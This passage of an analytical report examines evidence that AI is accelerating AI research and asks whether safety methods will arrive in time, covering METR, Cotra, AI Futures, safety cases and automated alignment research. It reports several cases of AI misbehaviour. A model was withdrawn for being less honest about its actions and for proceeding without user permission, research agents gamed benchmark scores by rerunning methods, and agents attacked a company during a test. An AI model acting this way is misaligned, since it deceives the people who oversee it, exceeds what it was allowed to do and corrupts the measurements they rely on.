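| Anthropic's figure in its document on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for uncertainty in the choice of data and method, so it excludes both 1.1 and 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the Anthropic series could be the better guide.

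METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at the Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that view hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

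### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Even a well-measured acceleration could come from more chips, more staff or a lucky run of discoveries rather than from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the *current* acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share of the whole year's extra progress should be lower than 80%.

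If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. This AI-attributable acceleration is the number that matters for feedback, and it depends on two uncertain estimates, the 1.9 and the 80%. With the same 80%, using the 1.4 estimate for all developers would lower it to 1.3, while using the top of METR's range would raise it to 2.6.

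Staff report a far larger effect. In informal polls, people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers felt faster with AI when it was slowing them down, which supports that caution. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

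Staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and does little important work entirely on its own. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life".

METR lists several reasons its estimate could be too high. AECI covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on these may be faster than elsewhere. Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. Other causes may also have contributed more than METR thinks. The estimate could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, if AI is about to automate more of the research, or if AECI understates gains in practical use. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so they may not fully measure how much better the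 newest models are.

An unusually slow baseline makes a later acceleration look larger. Suppose AECI grew by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. If a more typical earlier rate was 13 points a year, growth sped up by a factor of only about 1.5. Measuring the recent models more accurately would not correct this, because the error is in the baseline.

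### What readers can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusions and state which relied on missing material. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together.

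So the public has a conclusion and one series of benchmark scores, and has to trust METR for the rest. There is some reason to do so, because METR has tested models for years and published the 1.4 alongside the 1.9. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. But the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends more on the missing evidence than does the claim that there was an acceleration, so the 80% warrants a wider margin of error than the 1.9.

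Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on the day of publication. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

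### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy turns the assumption that AI will speed up its own development into a threshold that a company can test itself against. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and when automation of that research is a plausible cause.

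Anthropic's public account of its position changed quickly. In its August risk report, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public description was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have imagined a lower one.

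METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

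Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if one accepts METR's central estimate. The baseline is the weak point, because METR compared recent growth with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest sustained* rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch of faster growth, twice the average would not meet the threshold. The policy also covers overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. But the policy requires only that AI is plausibly the cause, and METR's evidence easily meets that requirement.

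### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

A doubled pace implies that AI is helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two, and Cotra estimates how much more in stages. She treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements. Compute kept growing at roughly its old rate, so better algorithms must account for all the extra speed. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier growth, they now have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they had supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

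She then uses the square-root formula for research output. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or four to nine times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. She thinks that after several months of this, AI may now be speeding up researchers about tenfold, as if each had ten days to work for every day that passes.

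The result is very sensitive to the square-root formula. Tripling research output takes nine times the labour under that formula, but about five times if labour matters twice as much as experiments, and 27 times if experiments matter twice as much as labour. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

She notes that it lines up well with the 12 times that staff report. That is weaker support than it looks, given METR's view of the polls. The staff's answers also concern their own work, which may be mostly writing code, while Cotra needs a speed-up of everything they do. Even the amount of code written, which is the easiest part to measure, is a poor guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

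Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up strictly. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having no AI but having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful, and said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it was. By Cotra's arithmetic, METR's estimate implies that Anthropic has since gone well past a fourfold speed-up. Readers who find this hard to believe have some reason to suspect that the true acceleration is nearer 1.3 than 2.

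Cotra's boldest claim is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She expects better AI to speed up researchers further, which would bring better AI sooner still. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the details. In terms of the earlier formula, extrapolating to superintelligence requires knowing both how much research output has risen so far and how fast the difficulty is rising. METR has estimated the first, but there is very little public evidence about the second.

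### How AI Futures revised its forecast

The AI Futures group published its response on 10 November. The main milestone it forecasts is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all the members think it will probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They named METR's report as the largest single reason.

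The group had been badly surprised. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, its model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. By that measure, progress was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although the group's grading in August had put progress as a whole behind it. Other informed people were surprised too. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

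Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get a new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
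| Full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations each extend one quantity and mostly ignore any further speed-up from automation. For the full model, the group simulated many futures with different settings and kept those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median arrival date for the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line result because the futures they kept include further automation and usually start with AI that has better research taste. In the median future, AI already matches a typical human researcher's taste in September 2026.

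That last detail is somewhat doubtful, because METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed for its November update. Designing a test is only one kind of research judgement, and those models may not have been Anthropic's best internal ones. The result was still poor for a skill at which AI was supposedly average two months earlier.

The group also tried adding an estimate for May 2026, when it thinks AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2. This moved the predictions later because, although a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast, most of the futures that reached 1.7 by November had been climbing even more steeply. In a made-up example, if AI added 10% to the pace of progress in May and 70% in November, its contribution grew sevenfold. Another sevenfold rise by the following May would make progress about 5.9 times as fast as the old rate. If AI had already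 added 20% in the first May, its contribution would have grown only 3.5-fold by November, and repeating that growth would make progress about 3.5 times as fast as the old rate.

Both points are uncertain, so the slope between them is even more uncertain. With a speed-up of 1.3 times in May and 1.5 times in November, which METR's range easily allows, the same method gives about 1.8 times by the following May. That would be important, but far from an explosion.

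Filtering also treats METR's estimate as though it were known to be right. Suppose a forecaster believes her model's 4%. She thinks METR would have published an estimate this high 70% of the time if the true figure were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.028 / 0.124, or about 23%.

She should take the report very seriously and still think the acceleration is probably lower. The argument fails if the 4% was a mistake, and Lifland and colleagues think their model was wrong somewhere, though they looked for the fault without reaching a strong conclusion. Until they find it, choosing a date from the few simulations that matched one observation is risky, because those simulations may match it for the wrong reasons.

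The simple methods agree fairly well on the second half of 2027 or a little later, but they aren't independent. Several use figures from Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues chose the methods and published the results within five days of reading METR's report. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

Their forecast is also conditional on no substantial slowdown, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for one. If a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher an 80% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, their overall forecast should be 60%.

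### Data from OpenAI and Google

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from companies' records of how AI performed on tasks their researchers gave it. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks. He compares this with a figure from Google, which released a chart like OpenAI's, but for a single period, with its Gemini Argon model. Google's agents reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes.

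Horizons inferred from the ECI were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. If horizons on real work double every four months, closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes even very large gaps quickly, but OpenAI's growth at the 80% level has been slow since June, so this gap has been widening.

AI with a short horizon can still speed up research, because people can give it small pieces of work and check the results. If a researcher gives AI pieces that would each take her 15 minutes, she might spend three minutes checking each one and have to do one in five herself. Each piece then takes her an average of 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes, so she gets through these pieces 2.5 times as fast.

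That is a large gain, but well below ten times. By Cotra's own steps, labour that is 2.5 times as fast improves algorithms about 1.6 times as fast (the square root of 2.5), before any allowance for discoveries getting harder. If algorithms supply half of all progress, the overall pace is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6, or 1.3 times the old rate, which is the bottom of METR's range. The three minutes of checking is an invented figure, and a company may gain a lot from long tasks that succeed only half the time, if failures do little harm. Researchers can also run many agents at once. But the example shows that data like OpenAI's and Google's fit a modest acceleration better than a doubling.

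The two kinds of evidence may differ because Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. METR's figures include Anthropic's unreleased models, for which nobody has published comparable task records. Naam therefore uses hardly any Anthropic data, and criticises the company for withholding it when OpenAI and Google have made such records public. If Anthropic published its success rates by task length, readers could see whether its agents are far better than OpenAI's or whether the evidence really conflicts.

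### Spending and catching up

Another explanation Naam offers for Anthropic's acceleration is that the company had been behind and was catching up. A developer that adopts others' methods can improve faster than the leaders for a while, but slows down when it reaches them. This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. It fits less well with unreleased models that continue to show rapid gains once the company has caught up, and more such models would count against it.

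The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's finding, because METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

Part of the spending may itself pay for AI's contribution. If Anthropic pays for thousands of copies of Claude to run experiments, the expense counts as both higher spending and automation. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI. For a forecaster, whether the gain came from spending or automation matters less than whether its cause can continue. Automation that gets cheaper with each model can speed up the development of the next one. But if each further gain needs a much larger budget, growth will slow when investors stop paying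 for it, as in any other industry.

The next year should distinguish these explanations better than the last one did. If AI gave a one-time boost to the pace of research, AECI should keep growing at about twice its old rate. If Anthropic was catching up, growth should fall back towards that of other leading developers. If feedback compounds, as in AI Futures' filtered model, growth should rise far above twice the old rate by mid-2027. That last forecast is unusually bold and quick to check, as long as the benchmarks behind AECI still have room for scores to rise. The arrival of a superhuman researcher will be harder to confirm because it depends on which team a company would prefer, and companies are unlikely to test this by dismissing all their researchers.

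## Forecasts that safety methods will arrive in time

If AI is speeding up its own development, companies have less time to make their safety methods work. Plans for advanced AI usually assume both that models will gain dangerous abilities and that researchers will learn to control those models. Wrongly expecting researchers to succeed is usually much worse than wrongly expecting the dangerous abilities.

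### What each mistake costs

Wrongly expecting dangerous abilities soon wastes time and money on early precautions. But if people put off precautions because they expect safety methods to improve, and the methods don't, a dangerous system may be running without adequate protection. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* therefore sets a policy of starting work on protections early, even against risks that are far from deployment.

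It is tempting to put this asymmetry into the forecast, by discounting safety improvements heavily and dangerous ones hardly at all. But that confuses how likely something is with what to do about it. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and would prevent a disaster that costs 100. If the disaster has probability p, the precaution is worth taking when

p × 100 > 5

or whenever p is above 5%. Now suppose the danger has arrived, and a new safety method might make the precaution unnecessary. Dropping the precaution saves 5, so it is worth doing only if the method has less than a 5% chance of failing. A sensible decision maker therefore prepares for a dangerous ability that is only 5% likely, but relies on a safety method only when she is 95% sure of it. She has not biased either probability.

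A forecaster who believes a risk is 3% but reports 10% "to be safe" would lead people to take precautions that aren't worthwhile. If those people also add their own safety margin, they count the same caution twice. Nobody can learn much from her record, because it doesn't contain her actual estimates.

The calculation is less helpful when the loss is human extinction, because a loss that large seems to justify almost any precaution at almost any probability. Precautions carry risks too. For example, a careful company that pauses may let a less careful one take the lead. Pausing is worthwhile only if it lowers the total risk, and judging whether it does requires a forecast of what the other company will do.

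### Whether safety improvements are less likely

Safety methods may still deserve a heavier discount if the evidence for them is weaker. The record of task horizons goes back to 2019, and no safety measure has a record as long and as widely used. Alignment can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

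Some protections did arrive when a company needed them. In September 2023 Anthropic promised a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for models that could be much more dangerous if stolen or misused. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the standard proved feasible and that the company applied it to relevant models in May 2025. ASL-3 relies on tools that engineers largely knew how to build, such as access controls and automatic filters for harmful requests. Its success is much weaker evidence that researchers will learn to tell when a model is deceiving them. As with chips, how much to discount a forecast should depend on whether it requires more work of a familiar kind or the solution to an unsolved problem.

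The two improvements are also linked, so a forecaster who estimates their dates separately will miss how one affects the other. Suppose AI is equally likely to become dangerous in 2028 or in 2032, and a safety method has a 50% chance of being ready by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2032. The method then has a 70% chance of being ready in time. But if AI becomes dangerous in 2028, that is probably because AI has sped up research, possibly including safety research. If that raises the 50% to 70%, the overall chance is 80%. If companies in a fast race neglect safety and the 50% falls to 30%, the overall chance is 60%.

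### Two goals for 2027

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, which Leike said had struggled to get computing power.

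The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends heavily on isolating models during training. That statement is about today's models, which should be easier to align than a superintelligence. OpenAI had called the goal very ambitious and had not guaranteed success, so this isn't a failed prediction in the ordinary sense. But anyone who had planned around the goal needed to discount it both for the difficulty of the science and for the chance that the company would stop backing the team.

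The second goal comes from Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he bet that a dependable "brain scan" for advanced models would take five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035, and feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The 2027 goal therefore seems to reflect when people would need the method more than how fast the research was going. Checking whether a dated safety goal was set this way helps in weighing it, because a deadline based on need is not evidence that anyone will meet it.

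It will be hard to tell whether the goal has been met. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end, and nobody can calculate the share of problems found without knowing how many there are. Researchers can get around the second difficulty by planting flaws themselves. Amodei described a trial in which one group gave a model a hidden flaw and several other groups found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

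Tools that look inside models are now in daily use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. In November 2026 OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will use models' internals to monitor and debug training runs, and Apollo Research will test whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. This is progress, but it also shows that OpenAI does not yet regard reliable detection as established.

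### AI systems as alignment researchers

OpenAI's 2023 plan depended on automating alignment research, and other companies have since taken up the idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that help build their successors could also help align them. The best evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, carried out in an Anthropic fellowship programme.

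They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours, and the agents could see one another's results. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

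(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would score 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, and that mean falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement.

For each failure, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in invented conversations.

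Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours on ideas for the same task. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

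Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is partly luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check for side effects was also loose, since it would have rejected a method only if instruction following fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

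In a second trial, closer to what the forecasts depend on, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so this is weaker evidence than a gain on a hidden benchmark. The trial also tested only a small capability gap, which is the easiest case for a weaker model aligning a stronger one. The two models were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half a doubling of the task horizon by Epoch AI's original rule of thumb.

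Chen and colleagues see ways automated alignment research could fall short. Some model failures have no benchmark because they are new or too rare in weaker models, so the AI agents doing the research would have nothing to work on. The agents could also cheat, as they did in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

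Alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get, because failures that show up only after days of work take a long time to test. Faster safety research can still leave people less safe if other research speeds up more. Suppose that at the old pace a safety method is three years away and the danger it guards against is four years away. If AI makes safety research 1.5 times as fast and other research twice as fast, both arrive in two years, and the method no longer comes a year before the danger.

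The study shows that AI can now reduce known, measurable alignment failures in small models, which was previously only a forecast. Forecasts that AI will align systems much stronger than itself still depend on progress in research where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

### What danger tests leave out

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, but users often get more out of a model after the tests, with better prompts, tools or extra training. Drawing out abilities this way is called *elicitation*. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argued that no team of testers can match what the whole internet will find, so developers must set their thresholds lower to allow for it. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* accepts that testers can't guarantee they have found every ability, and adds that there is no clear line between trying extremely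 hard to elicit an ability and training the model to have it.

Anthropic published these reflections in May 2024, just before the AI summit in Seoul, along with its evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus. In the report, its teams informally estimated what three more months of work on elicitation would do, without any further pretraining. They gave a 30% chance of crossing a warning line for autonomous action, 30% for at least one line on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks. If these risks were independent, the chance of crossing at least one line would be

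1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 53%.

If the same advance in elicitation would cross several lines at once, the chance could be as low as 30%.

Crossing a warning line, which Anthropic called a "yellow line", would not have meant the model was dangerous. The yellow-line tests were easier versions of tests for "red-line" abilities. One task, for example, left out registering a misspelled web address. A member of Anthropic's staff explained that the red lines were also set short of real danger, by a factor of six in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

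The remaining margin depends on how often the company tests. Anthropic tested again whenever a model had used four times the computation of the last one tested. If a model was just below the red line at one test, its successor could have used four times as much computation by the next, while the danger would begin at six times as much. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for gains from elicitation between tests. If three months of better tools and prompts improved the model as much as doubling its computation, they would more than use up that margin. Anthropic also tested its best model again every three months, which would catch some of these gains but not those made by someone who had stolen the model.

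*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that models should be tested more often. One ability, learning from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation, and the paper concludes that a dangerous change might need only a threefold increase or less. One ability is weak evidence of how others will emerge, but testing more often takes little effort and would help guard against a sudden jump.

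When a reader asked how high the 30% would have to be before Anthropic acted as though the line had been crossed, the staff member replied that the margin already covered this. The staff member added that tying a pause to the estimate would disrupt other work, including work on protections, and might distort the estimates. The last point is a good one, because forecasters have a reason to keep their numbers low if a high number stops a project. But a forecast that can't affect any decision does nothing for safety, so it should at least determine when the next test happens. The question itself was also unclear, since the staff member had been thinking of new warning lines that Anthropic had yet to write, while some colleagues may have meant the existing ones.

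Anthropic has continued to ask its staff what its models could do with three more months of work on the tools and instructions around them. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 document on Claude Mythos Preview, 1 of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after that work. Anthropic can check these forecasts by asking again three months later, which could build a record of how well its staff predict what three more months of work will add.

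### If-then commitments

Companies can avoid some forecasting by making if-then commitments. They promise to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain ability, and to pause if the protections aren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such conditions for pausing in the policies it compares. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is another example. If-then commitments don't require anyone to know when the ability will arrive, so people with very different timelines can support the same rule.

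But the rule still depends on a forecast of how long the protections will take. Anthropic took 20 months to go from announcing ASL-3 to using it. In that time, task horizons grow about sevenfold if they double every seven months, and 32-fold if they double every four. So if a company doesn't want to pause, and starts work on protections only when a model crosses the warning line, it has to set that line much further below the dangerous level of capability when progress speeds up.

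The company also has to keep its promise. Anthropic had said it would define the next level, ASL-4, before doing anything that required ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in 2025, the forum article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that the company had changed this commitment. A later correction noted that a document linked from Anthropic's website did show the change. Version 3.0 of the policy, from 2026, went further. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says this version broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

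The new policy includes a public list of safety goals, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as "ambitious but achievable" but not hard commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of them, which were to launch research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security and to finish an internal report. A company can be confident of starting a project on time, but a forecast that safety methods will arrive in time depends on the project succeeding, so a forecaster should give little weight to goals that measure only effort.

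OpenAI's recent decisions are better evidence that such rules can bind a company. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI then found signs that its Astra model might reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security reported on 19 August that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. The run restarted on 28 August. The delay was costly, but outsiders can't tell whether it produced enough new evidence, because OpenAI didn't specify how much it required when it announced the condition.

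### Forecasts that the law asks for

Developers of the most capable AI models can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. OpenAI (2026) describes how the company's practices fit the code and a similar law in California.

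A forecast of when models will reach a risk level is useful only alongside an estimate of how long the protections will take. Suppose a company gives a 50% chance that its models will reach the next risk level within 24 months and a 10% chance within 10 months, and the protections take 20 months. If the company accepts a 50% chance of being ready in time, it has four months to spare. If it wants a 90% chance, it needed to start ten months ago. The company should also plan around a pessimistic date for the protections, since projects often run late.

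The code does not require companies to publish the full document containing these estimates, so regulators will be able to compare the estimates with what happened, but outsiders may not.

### Making the case before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

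An if-then commitment usually lets a company continue until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires it to stop until it has shown that continuing is safe. A safety case therefore can't count safety methods that the company only expects to have.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that an urgent alert should be able to pause a run automatically. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and that any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. By November, OpenAI said it was using safety cases.

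A safety case for training still contains a forecast, because it must cover abilities that the model may gain after the company approves the run. OpenAI admits that this makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and calls full safety cases an aspiration. thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they rely on a list of known risks. He also wants any attempt by a model to break the rules to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. That would give forecasters more data, since blocked attempts should be more common than successful ones. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company.

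OpenAI has since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. The first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The company suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model that improved mainly through better reasoning could therefore become dangerous before its measured capability reached the agreed level.

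### Acting before the evidence is complete

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments base on early, limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prepare.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report illustrates the dilemma. The report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of later tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The conclusion was right, but much of the evidence for it came after the model was already in use, when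 a dangerous model would have been causing harm.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence regulation should require. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can cause risks to be neglected. Companies hold much of the evidence and influence which questions researchers study, and tobacco firms once used demands for more research to delay regulation. The paper lists 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence, such as making developers document and report risks. Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, writing in *Science* the same year, put more weight on basing policy on scientific understanding, but they also want governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies, protect outside researchers and track harms.

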